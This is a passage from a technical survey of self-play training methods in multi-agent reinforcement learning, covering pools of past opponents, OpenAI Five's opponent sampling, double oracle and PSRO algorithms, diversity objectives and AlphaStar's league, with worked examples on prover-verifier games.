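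In the much larger game of Limit Texas Hold'em, the method lost to the three best programs from a 2014 computer poker competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of it per hand. That was a strong result in 2016 for a system with no built-in knowledge of poker, but it is now of historical interest, and other researchers had already essentially solved the game in 2015. The matches used a version that always took the average policy's most probable action, so they don't directly test the mixed strategy the theory is about.

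### Pools of checkpoints

According to Zhang and colleagues, more recent systems often draw past policies at random instead of maintaining the two memories. The simplest version saves checkpoints at regular intervals and draws uniformly from all of them.

A pool of this kind only loosely follows fictitious play, which adds a complete best response in each round. Most pools instead contain snapshots of one network taken during training, and consecutive snapshots may differ little. Training against a pool also exposes a network to the average of its past opponents, but doesn't produce a network that plays that average.

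Qin and colleagues propose a way to get a usable average from a pool of policies. They freeze each trained policy as a sub-model, add a new sub-model each round, and train a selector network to choose between them at every point in the game. New training can't overwrite old skills because the old sub-models are frozen, but the model grows with every round.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a uniform pool for one stage of its training. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe this stage in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They started with a network that imitated human experts and improved it by reinforcement learning. In each iteration, the current network played 128 games against a random member of the pool. Every 500 iterations they added the current network to the pool, which came to about 20 checkpoints over 10,000 iterations. The final network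 beat the imitation network in more than 80 per cent of games.

Silver and colleagues said they used the pool to prevent overfitting to the current policy. Go players take turns and see the whole board, so some deterministic strategy is as good as any mixture of strategies, and a network large enough to represent that strategy need not cycle. In such a game, a pool mainly protects against forgetting.

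### How far back to sample

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) found in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that old opponents also help a learner that has fallen behind. They trained simulated bodies to compete in physical games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs. When two four-legged "ants" raced for opposite goals and each trained only against the other's latest version, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. Random old versions gave the weaker learner opponents it could sometimes beat, and training became more stable.

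They then varied how old the sampled opponents could be. If v is the number of the latest checkpoint, the program picks an opponent uniformly at random from the checkpoints between δv and v, so δ = 1 allows only the latest version and δ = 0 allows the whole history. They trained sumo wrestlers with four values of δ and matched them against one another at equal amounts of training. The table gives each wrestler's average win rate against the other three. The remaining games were losses or draws.

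| Opponents used in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| More recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best window of past versions differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest the windows differed because an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so an agent learns little from playing it, while an untrained ant in a small arena is still a reasonable opponent.

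These win rates measure strength against three other wrestlers, and an opponent trained to beat the winner might still succeed. A window is also riskier in a game where old strategies remain useful, as Hernandez and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors.

Some games hardly need a pool of past opponents. *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training agents to play Pong, a simple video game of table tennis. One drew opponents from a queue of the last five checkpoints, with a new checkpoint added every 250,000 steps. The other used a chain of agents, in which each agent continued training from the one before it, played only against that predecessor, and was succeeded by the next once it was winning by a wide margin. Only the first stage was against the original opponent, but the seventh agent still beat that opponent with an average score of 20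 in a game played to 21. The final agent from the queue scored 20.4, so there was little sign of forgetting that a larger pool could have prevented.

A pool of past versions contains only the strategies that one training run found. Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for a long time played well against their own opponent but not against opponents from other runs. Training three policies together, each against current and past versions of all three, clearly improved the humanoid wrestler but made little difference for the ant.

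### A fixed share for the latest opponent

Under uniform sampling, the learner plays the newest opponent less often as the pool grows. With 100 checkpoints, it meets that opponent in one game in a hundred, so it gets little practice against the strongest current play. Many systems therefore reserve a fixed share of games, p, for the latest version and divide the rest equally among the other K − 1 checkpoints, which each get (1 − p)/(K − 1). *ColosseumRL* (2019), a framework for games with several players, combined this rule with a window, giving the latest version 80 per cent of games and dividing the other 20 per cent among the 3 or 15 versions before it.

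Giving past provers a 20 per cent share of training may protect the verifier less than it appears to. The verifier that catches both kinds of error with probability 0.8 keeps both skills only if more than one seventh of its training errors are of the kind that the current prover has abandoned. If half of the past provers hid that kind, it makes up only 10 per cent of the training errors, and training still favours the narrow verifier. A 40 per cent share would raise this to 20 per cent, which is enough.

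OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, also played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version, but it did not divide the remaining 20 per cent equally. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, each past version i had a quality score q_i, and the program drew it with probability

p_i = e^(q_i) / Σ_j e^(q_j).

Every 10 iterations the current version joined the pool, with a score equal to the highest already there. If a past version won a game, its score stayed the same. If it lost, the program updated the score to

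q_i − η/(N·p_i),

where N is the number of past versions and η, here a learning rate, was 0.01.

Dividing by p_i corrects for how often each version plays. If the current model beats version i with probability w_i, the expected fall in q_i per game against the past is

p_i · w_i · η/(N·p_i) = η·w_i/N,

which depends on the win rate and not on how often the version appears. Suppose there are 100 past versions with equal scores, and the current model always beats one of them but beats another only half the time. After 20,000 games against the past, with the pool and the win rates held fixed, the first score has fallen by about 2 and the second by about 1. The second version is then e, or about 2.7, times as likely to appear as the first.

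Scores never rise, but an old version can start to appear more often again if the current model forgets how to beat it. Its score then stops falling while the others continue to fall, so its share of games grows. This can take a long time. A version whose score is 5 below the rest appears about 150 times less often than each of them, and the others would each have to lose roughly 500 games before their scores fell to the same level.

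Researchers can also use the scores to roughly track progress. Early in OpenAI Five's training, the probability of choosing a past version as an opponent dropped steeply with its age because new versions quickly became better than old ones. Later the program played against many more past versions, which suggests that improvement had slowed.

OpenAI Five defeated the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 public games. These wins don't show that 80 to 20 was the right split. Experiments at this scale were so expensive that OpenAI chose many details of the system based on preliminary tests or for historical reasons.

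In 2026, Rho and colleagues used a simpler pool to train simulated robots at sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. The latest checkpoint was the opponent in 60 to 80 per cent of the games, and all earlier ones shared the rest equally. They ran 4,096 copies of the game in parallel, and a separate opponent network for each would have taken too much memory. They therefore divided the copies into 10 groups, with one opponent per group, and drew new opponents every 200 updates. A new checkpoint joined the pool every 2,000 updates.

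Because of the grouping, most of the pool is idle at any moment. If the latest checkpoint gets 70 per cent of the groups, about three groups face an older opponent at a time. With 30 older checkpoints in the pool, each returns about once every 2,000 updates, which is long enough for the learner to lose a skill that only that checkpoint exercises.

Rho and colleagues trained their policies for 70,000 updates, then played the final versions against checkpoints from throughout training, with 1,000 games per pairing in each of three runs. The final policies won or drew more than half of their games against every checkpoint, and the boxing policy won more than 80 per cent against every version except itself. The test shows little forgetting, but it doesn't include a comparison with plain self-play, so it can't show how much the pool of past opponents helped.

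Other recent systems change which policies enter the pool or how often each one plays. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) adds a policy only when its Elo rating is 10 points above the best so far. This keeps the pool small, but it excludes any policy with an unusual style and an ordinary rating, even one that would expose a weakness. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours opponents that are difficult for the learner, because uniform sampling wastes games on opponents that are much too weak or too strong.

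### Stored outputs or stored checkpoints

Sometimes it's enough to keep an old opponent's output and discard the network itself. Image generation provides an early example. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) used a similar pair to make computer-drawn pictures of eyes look like photographs, then used the pictures to train a program that estimates where a person is looking.

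Shrivastava and colleagues' discriminator tended to focus on the latest images, so the generator could bring back flaws that the discriminator no longer detected. To prevent this, they kept a buffer of earlier generated images. Half of the generated images in each training batch came from the current generator and half from the buffer, and after each step new images replaced a random part of the buffer. The gaze-estimation program's average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it.

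Training the discriminator on old images alongside new ones stops it from forgetting the generator's earlier flaws. A single discriminator can learn to reject every image the generator has ever made, because all of them are fakes. However, random replacement gradually removes old images from the buffer. If each step replaces 1 per cent of the buffer, half of the images from any given moment are gone after about 69 steps. Reservoir sampling would keep early and late images in equal proportion, which matters if the generator takes a long time to return to an old flaw.

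Stored images can't help the generator in the same way, because training against an old discriminator requires running that discriminator on the generator's new images. *Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) therefore stores past generators and discriminators. In its simplest example, the real data are coin flips that come up 1 a quarter of the time. If each network responds optimally to only its opponent's latest version, the generator switches forever between producing only 0s and only 1s. If each network trains against all of its opponent's past versions, each generator still produces only one of the two values, but the share of 1s averaged across the stored generators approaches a quarter.

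Ge and colleagues also prove that, with large enough networks, the newest discriminator approaches the optimal one by itself, but for the generator the guarantee covers only the mixture. Training against past opponents can therefore produce a discriminator that is usable on its own, along with a collection of generators that works only as a whole.

The same distinction applies to language models. A prover finishes its solution before the verifier reads it, so the verifier cannot influence the text. A file of old solutions is therefore as good for training the verifier as the old provers themselves, provided it is large and varied enough. It also takes much less storage, since a solution of about 1,000 words takes up a few kilobytes, while a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, enough for more than two million such solutions. However, the verifier may memorise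 a small file, whereas an old prover can write fresh solutions to new problems. Training a prover against past verifiers always requires the verifiers themselves, because they have to score new text.

Stored outputs also fail in exchanges with several turns, because they can't respond to what a new opponent says. Suppose an old debater defended the third step of a solution because its critic attacked that step. If a new critic attacks the fifth step, the stored reply doesn't answer the objection, and the critic doesn't learn how that debater would have responded. An old checkpoint can read the new objection and reply to it. A judge that only reads finished debates can still learn from stored transcripts, because its verdict comes after the last turn.

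Neural fictitious self-play learns a game with many turns from stored play, but it relies on situations that recur. Each record in its first memory shows what followed an action in a given situation, and a small poker game returns to the same situations often. Two long arguments in ordinary language almost never follow the same sequence of words, so a record of how an opponent answered one is much weaker evidence about the other.

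## Which past opponents should be kept, and with what weights?

A uniform pool gives every saved checkpoint the same share of training games, no matter how weak it is or how similar it is to neighbouring checkpoints. OpenAI Five used a rule of thumb, based on quality scores, to shift games towards opponents that still beat the current agent. Researchers can instead calculate the weights using game theory. They play the saved policies against one another, record the results in a table, and find the equilibrium of the game it defines. The equilibrium assigns each policy a probability, which is used as its weight. They then train a best response to this weighted mixture and add it to the pool.

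This method can reach an exact equilibrium after adding a few policies, which fictitious play often never does. But until the method adds the last policy, its mixture can be as easy to beat as the policy it started with.

### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised the double oracle algorithm for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent decides where to hide sensors. There are far too many possible routes to list. But a route-finding program can quickly find the best route against any given mixture of sensor positions. A procedure that returns a best response in this way is an oracle, and the algorithm uses one for each player:

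1. Give each player one arbitrary strategy.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which each player may use only the strategies found so far.
3. Find each player's best response, out of all the strategies in the full game, to the other player's equilibrium mixture.
4. If neither response improves on the restricted equilibrium, stop. Otherwise add the responses and go back to step 2.

In the example of the verifier that can look for only one of two errors, training starts with a verifier that looks for error A and a prover that hides error A.

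| Round | Verifiers found | Provers found | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Look for A, hide A | 0.7 |
| 2 | A | A, B | Look for A, hide B | 0.7 |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | Half and half on both sides | 0 |

Two additions are enough to reach the equilibrium, with its catch rate of 0.55.

The best responses also show how far the algorithm still has to go. If the restricted equilibrium is (p, q) and A is the table of payoffs to the row player, the value of the full game lies between two bounds:

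min_j (Aᵀ·p)_j ≤ value ≤ max_i (A·q)_i.

The difference between the bounds is the duality gap from fictitious play, so the algorithm gets its exploitability without extra computation and can stop once that is small enough. In round 2 the bounds are 0.2 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.7.

In a finite game the algorithm always ends, because every round either ends it or adds a new strategy to the pool, and the number of strategies is finite. It ends when neither player's best response is new. Both responses were then already available in the restricted game, where neither player could gain by switching from the equilibrium. No other strategy does better than a best response, so neither player can gain in the full game either, and the restricted game's equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

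It usually stops long before that. On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible sensor positions, McMahan and colleagues needed 30 iterations and 18 seconds, while solving the whole game by linear programming took about 2.4 hours.

### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) adapted double oracle to neural networks. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each response by reinforcement learning and estimates the payoff table by playing games. PSRO can use any rule, called the meta-strategy solver, to turn the table into weights, called the meta-strategy.

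```
put one policy in each player's pool
play the policies against each other and record the average scores
repeat:
    calculate weights for each pool from the table of scores
    for each player:
        create a new policy
        for many games:
            draw an opponent from the other pool, using its weights
            play the game and train the new policy on the result
        add the new policy to the player's pool
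    play the new policies against everything in the other pool
    add the average scores to the table
```

The payoff table grows with the square of the number of policies on each side. Going from 20 policies to 21 on each side adds 41 pairings. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 3,000 games for each pairing. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the standard error of each entry is at most 0.018.

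Several familiar methods are versions of PSRO with different solvers. The table shows the weights for a pool of three finished policies and a fourth that is still training.

| Weights on policies 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | Plain self-play |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | Best response to the last finished policy |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the payoff table for 1 to 3, and 0 for 4 | Double oracle |

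Fixed shares may supply too few old errors to preserve a broad verifier's skills, and equilibrium weights solve this problem too. Suppose the example also allows the broad verifier that catches either error with probability 0.8. Double oracle would then continue past round 3, because against an even mixture of provers the broad verifier catches 0.8 of the errors and the narrow ones catch only 0.55. Once the broad verifier joins the pool, it is the only verifier used in equilibrium, and the provers' weights on each error lie between one seventh and six sevenths. No narrow verifier does better than the broad one within that range, so nobody has to guess the right share.

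An equilibrium often gives zero weight to many members of the pool, so a new policy gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues expected policies trained this way to play badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches, so they also tried solvers that give every policy a minimum weight. One of these, projected replicator dynamics, gradually raises the weights of policies that score above average.

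The argument that double oracle ends at an equilibrium doesn't require a zero-sum game, so it also covers Shapley's game, in which fictitious play never settles. But outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium of the payoff table can be hard to compute, and there may be several equilibria, some much better than others. For example, double oracle would stop immediately if a prover-verifier game started from the equilibrium in which the prover is uninformative and the verifier ignores it.

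### Rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock

Suppose both pools contain only rock. The best response is paper, which joins both pools. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the restricted game is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. The table compares this equilibrium with the least exploitable mixture of rock and paper.

| Pool | Double oracle's mixture | Exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Exploitability |
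|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | All rock | 2 | All rock | 2 |
| Rock, paper | All paper | 2 | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 2/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | 1/3 each | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle makes no measurable progress until the pool holds every move. If training had stopped after one addition, the resulting policy would always play paper, which is no safer than always playing rock. The same happens in larger, circular versions of the game with an odd number of moves. With 51 moves, the only equilibrium uses all 51, so any method that adds one move at a time has to add them all.

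The example also shows why a pool should keep policies that currently have no weight. Rock's weight falls to zero when paper joins the pool but returns to a third when scissors does. A program that deleted every zero-weight policy to save space would delete rock, add scissors, delete paper because scissors beats it, and then add rock again, repeating the cycle that the pool was meant to stop.

Exploitability can even rise as strategies are added. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three strategies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. With only the first strategy in the population, exploitability is 2. After the second is added, double oracle always plays it, and exploitability rises to 4. In a ten-strategy version of this game, exploitability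 rose at every iteration except the last.

### Weights that are safe to stop with

Exploitability can rise when the game being solved also limits the opponent to known strategies. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues propose anytime double oracle, which solves a separate game for each player. That player may mix only the strategies in its pool, but the opponent may use any strategy in the full game. The solution is the least exploitable mixture of the pool. In the three-strategy example, it plays the first strategy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3 instead of rising to 4.

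This exploitability cannot rise from one iteration to the next, because the larger pool can still form every mixture that the smaller one could, but it may stay the same for a while. How the algorithm breaks ties also matters. Against one third rock and two thirds paper, paper and scissors are equally good responses, and the algorithm picks scissors because it is new to the pool. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no such rule and might learn paper again.

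Anytime PSRO trains a single opponent throughout each iteration, because a large game has too many possible opponents to search them all. The opponent learns to beat the current mixture of the pool, while the program shifts the mixture towards the policies that do best against that opponent. One way to do this is to multiply each policy's weight by e^(η·score) after each update, where η sets how fast the weights change. If the opponent were always an exact best response and the program found each mixture to within ε of the least exploitable one, exploitability could rise by at most 2ε in an iteration.

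Self-play PSRO adds a second policy to each pool in every iteration. It trains this policy against the opponent that is learning to beat the pool, and saves the policy's average over training instead of its final version. The average can be a mixed strategy, and one mixed strategy may replace many pure ones. In the circle game with 51 moves, a single policy that plays every move equally often would bring exploitability to zero. Self-play is not guaranteed to find such a policy, but a rough approximation can still help.

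McAleer and colleagues tested the methods with neural networks on Liar's Dice, a small version of the game Battleship, and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times. Self-play PSRO had much lower exploitability than the others in the early iterations. The comparison didn't count the games that ordinary PSRO needs to fill its payoff table, which favoured ordinary PSRO. But self-play PSRO tended to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO, and sometimes got slightly worse. The researchers suggest switching to anytime PSRO after a while, though they have no rule for when.

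These methods solve the problem of stopping early better than the problem of building a good pool. In the rock-paper-scissors table, both sets of weights belong to the same pools. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the general form of this objection, which is that the least exploitable mixture of a growing pool never gets worse, whichever solver chose the training opponents. Researchers could therefore train with one set of weights and deploy another. According to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), standard PSRO uses a single solver for both.

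### How long double oracle can take

Double oracle is guaranteed to end, but it can take impractically long when the number of strategies is enormous. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the algorithm can take exponentially many iterations even when one strategy per player is enough for equilibrium.

Their main example is a game in which two players each pick a number. The player with the bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one, and equal numbers are a draw. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the largest number allowed. If both start from 0, the best response is 1, because it scores 2 and anything larger scores only 1. The equilibrium of the restricted game is then 1, the best response to that is 2, and so on. Exploitability stays at 4 until the largest number is added to the pool.

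The players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. Each extra digit then adds only a few positions to the game but doubles how many numbers they can choose from. With 20 digits, double oracle starting from 0 has to add more than a million strategies to each pool. Starting from random numbers reduces that number only by a constant factor.

This game has no cycles, since a bigger number always beats a smaller one. The algorithm is slow because the best response to each number is only one step better. A less exact learner might do better, because it could choose a much larger number even though that wins only 1.

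Zhang and Sandholm have similar results for simpler kinds of game, but under less favourable assumptions about the choices the algorithm leaves open.

| Kind of zero-sum game | Starting strategies | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Players can't see each other's moves | Random | No ties occur |
| Players can see the full state of the game | Random | The slowest choice among equally good responses |
| Players can see the full state, and only one sequence of moves leads to each position | The slowest choice | The slowest choice among equilibria and among responses |

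The result in the last row fails if the algorithm adds a response only when it improves the score by some minimum amount, but the other two still hold. Zhang and Sandholm also note that the algorithm tends to converge very fast in practice, often in tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games far too large to list.

No solver that uses only the payoff table can remove the problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved that for any such solver and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all N first. Some of these games have a single-strategy equilibrium that another solver could reach in three iterations, but it would need access to payoffs outside the table.

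Their method, Global PSRO, gathers some of this outside information. In each round it trains candidate responses to several mixtures of the pool, most of them random. For each candidate, it then estimates the population exploitability of the enlarged pool, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of that pool could have. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate to the pool, together with the opponent trained to test that candidate.

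Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared solvers on 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, using equal numbers of training steps. They average the two players' gains instead of adding them, so their figures are half as large as on the scale used above. AlphaRank weights each policy by how often it would appear if players kept switching to better replies over a long period.

| Solver | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
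|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the table | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The estimates of population exploitability are noisy. Adding policies can't raise the true value, yet the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, and the one for equal weights rose from 0.200 to 0.254 later in training. Differences of about 0.05 could therefore be measurement error. Anytime PSRO had a clear lead over equilibrium weights early on, as its design would suggest, but by the end these two, equal weights and AlphaRank were too close to rank. The solver that guarantees every policy a minimum weight did worst.

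This kind of error is too small to explain Global PSRO's lead. Part of that lead may come from using one network for many policies, but other versions of PSRO with a shared network got no lower than 0.132. In smaller games, most of the advantage disappeared when Zhang, Yang and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead of the one with the best estimate.

### When the trained response is not the best one

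Double oracle's stopping rule relies on exact best responses. If each trained response is within ε of the best and neither improves on the restricted equilibrium, then neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, so the restricted equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game. But with reinforcement learning, ε is unknown. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) therefore calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". Bighashdel and colleagues report a similar term, "resource-bounded" equilibrium, for a result that nobody could refute with the available computing power.

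Estimated exploitability can be far below the true value. Suppose that in round 1 of the verifier example, training never finds a prover that hides error B. Neither side's trained response improves on the current pair, so PSRO stops with a verifier that looks only for A. The estimated exploitability is zero, but the true value is 0.7. An estimate based on trained opponents can show that a policy is weak, but a low estimate may only mean that training failed to find strong opponents.

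Training can also produce a response that scores worse than the current mixture. The double oracle method in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* (2025) discards such responses. If a poor response is kept, a solver that computes equilibrium weights can give it zero weight, so it only adds the games needed to fill in its row of the payoff table. With equal weights, it takes up a share of all later training.

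Imperfect responses also change how much weight the solver should give old results. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) studies a variant that adjusts its weights after every round of play instead of solving the restricted game each time. Online double oracle, an earlier method of this kind, resets all weights to be equal whenever a strategy joins the pool. Virtual double oracle instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have earned had it been there from the start. This takes little calculation, because a strategy's total score over t rounds is t times its score against the opponent's average strategy. If two existing strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new strategy's past performance earns it a 3, the new shares are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

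With exact best responses, using the full history gave the lowest exploitability of the weight-adjusting methods on Leduc Hold'em. Wang and colleagues then weakened the responses in two tests. In one, each decision in the response had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. In the other, the response was exact but answered a sample of ten opponents instead of the whole mixture. In both tests, using the full history did worse than resetting the weights on Leduc Hold'em and four-card Goofspiel. Dividing the history's influence by 50 worked best on those games, although the researchers tried only two such settings and chose between them after seeing the results. Their explanation is that early, noisy responses get too much influence. Reinforcement learning produces both kinds of error, so a solver that relies heavily on old scores is risky in neural training.

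Their guarantee for virtual double oracle is also limited because it bounds only what opponents already in the pool could gain, not what an undiscovered strategy could. This limit applies to any pool, so a defender may look close to equilibrium against every attacker in the pool and still be easy for a new one to beat.

### Adding policies because they are different

Diversity objectives try to discover missing strategies by rewarding a new policy for being unlike the pool as well as for winning. Training then maximises something like

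score against the mixture + λ · distance from the existing policies,

where λ sets the importance of being different. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, some methods measure distance by how policies behave, for example by which actions they take in which situations. Others compare results, so that two policies count as different if they win and lose against different opponents.

The mathematical case for diversity is based on a pool's policy hull, the set of all mixtures the pool can form. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) proves that if one pool's hull contains another's, the first pool's population exploitability is no higher than the second's. Having more mixtures to choose from can't make the best one worse, which is also the reasoning behind anytime double oracle. Earlier diversity measures tried to widen the range of results in the payoff table, which doesn't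 guarantee that exploitability won't rise.

However, "no higher" is a weak guarantee, because adding a useless policy also satisfies it. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three. Adding it to a pool of rock and paper would make the pool more diverse but leave its population exploitability at 2/3, while adding scissors would bring it to zero. An attacker that writes gibberish is also unlike any earlier attacker, but a defender learns little from it. A large λ can also pull a policy away from the best response, because the best response is sometimes similar to a policy already in the pool.

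Balduzzi and colleagues' rectified Nash method encourages diversity in another way. Each policy trains only against opponents that it already beats or draws with, so it builds on its strengths instead of repairing its weaknesses. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues tested the method on random games, where it did better than double oracle but worse than anytime double oracle. They left it out of their main comparison because it doesn't always converge to equilibrium.

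Zhang, Yang and colleagues' experiment on 13-card Goofspiel included a diversity objective with four of the solvers. After 19.2 million steps, it had made population exploitability higher with all four. These are the figures after 153.6 million steps:

| Solver | Without diversity | With diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the table | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 |
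| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 |

Diversity therefore slowed early progress and may have helped later. The largest improvement came with equal weights, but it is less impressive than it looks because the estimate without diversity had been as low as 0.200 earlier in the same training. None of the four differences is much larger than the measurement error.

Diversity may be more useful for proposing policies than for deciding which ones to keep. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used it to vary the candidates in Global PSRO, but still chose among them by estimated population exploitability. Results improved most on Leduc Hold'em, and the gains in the other games were smaller or inconsistent.

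## What does a league add to a pool of past selves?

A pool of past selves contains only the strategies that one agent used during training. If a prover has never hidden a certain kind of error, the verifier won't practise finding it, however the prover's old checkpoints are weighted. A league tries to fill this gap by adding agents, called exploiters, that train only to beat particular members of the pool. An exploiter can be useful even if it is a poor player in general, because if it wins with a single trick, the agent it beats can then train against that trick.

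DeepMind built the best-known league for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Exploiters made AlphaStar stronger in DeepMind's own tests, but human players still found strategies that it handled badly. In a more recent experiment with a fighting game, a newly trained opponent beat a league's agent in about 94 per cent of games.

### AlphaStar's three kinds of agent

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals and colleagues explain why an agent may never discover some strategies by itself. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. Its first clumsy attempts to use aircraft will lose more games than its usual play, so training steers it away from aircraft, and its past selves won't have used them either.

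AlphaStar's league had 12 learning agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races, which have different units. All 12 started as networks trained to imitate human games. Frozen copies of the agents regularly joined the league, which gained almost 900 members in 44 days.

| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the human-imitating network |
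|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past members, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past copies while it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All past members | When it beats every member in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

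The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to use. A main exploiter trains against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, then is reset to its starting point and trains again. Without the reset, it would probably keep refining its last successful attack. A league exploiter trains to find a strategy that beats every member of the league. Main exploiters don't train against it, so its strategy can have obvious weaknesses.

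A newly reset main exploiter may lose nearly every game to a strong main agent, which gives it little to learn from. While its win rate is below 20 per cent, it therefore plays some of its games against earlier copies of the main agents.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Instead of sampling its pool uniformly, AlphaStar used prioritized fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to the learner's current results. If the learner beats past opponent i with probability x_i, the program picks that opponent with probability

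f(x_i) / Σ_j f(x_j),

where the sum covers every opponent in the pool. Vinyals and colleagues used two versions of f:

f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that are hardest to beat, more strongly as p increases

f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength.

The first was the default. The second was used for main exploiters and struggling main agents. It is the variance of a single game's result, so it gives the most weight to games that both sides are about equally likely to win.

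Suppose the pool has four past opponents, and the learner's win rates against them are 0.95, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. With p = 1, their weights are 0.05, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. These add up to 1.65, so the hardest opponent gets 0.8/1.65, or 48.5 per cent, of the games.

| Learner's win rate | Uniform | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 31.5% |
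| 0.5 | 25% | 30.3% | 25.4% | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 48.5% | 65.1% | 24.0% |

Under uniform sampling, the learner would win about 59 per cent of its training games. With (1 − x)² weighting, it would win only 32 per cent, because two thirds of those games would be against the opponent that usually beats it.

Prioritization matters most when a pool contains a rare but effective exploiter. Suppose the learner beats 99 opponents 90 per cent of the time and one exploiter 10 per cent. Uniform sampling gives the exploiter 1 per cent of the games, so the learner could ignore it and still have a good average. Weighting each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against it, gives the exploiter 0.81/(0.81 + 99 × 0.01), or 45 per cent. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximizing the learner's worst result instead of its average.

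The weights can also respond quickly to forgetting. If the learner's win rate against the easiest of the four opponents fell from 0.95 to 0.4, that opponent's share under (1 − x)² would jump from 0.3 to 27 per cent. But the share changes only once the estimated win rate is updated, and the learner would meet that opponent in only about one in 400 training games. If the learner's estimated win rate against an opponent were exactly 1, that opponent would never be selected. AlphaStar therefore ran separate evaluation games to keep its estimates up to date.

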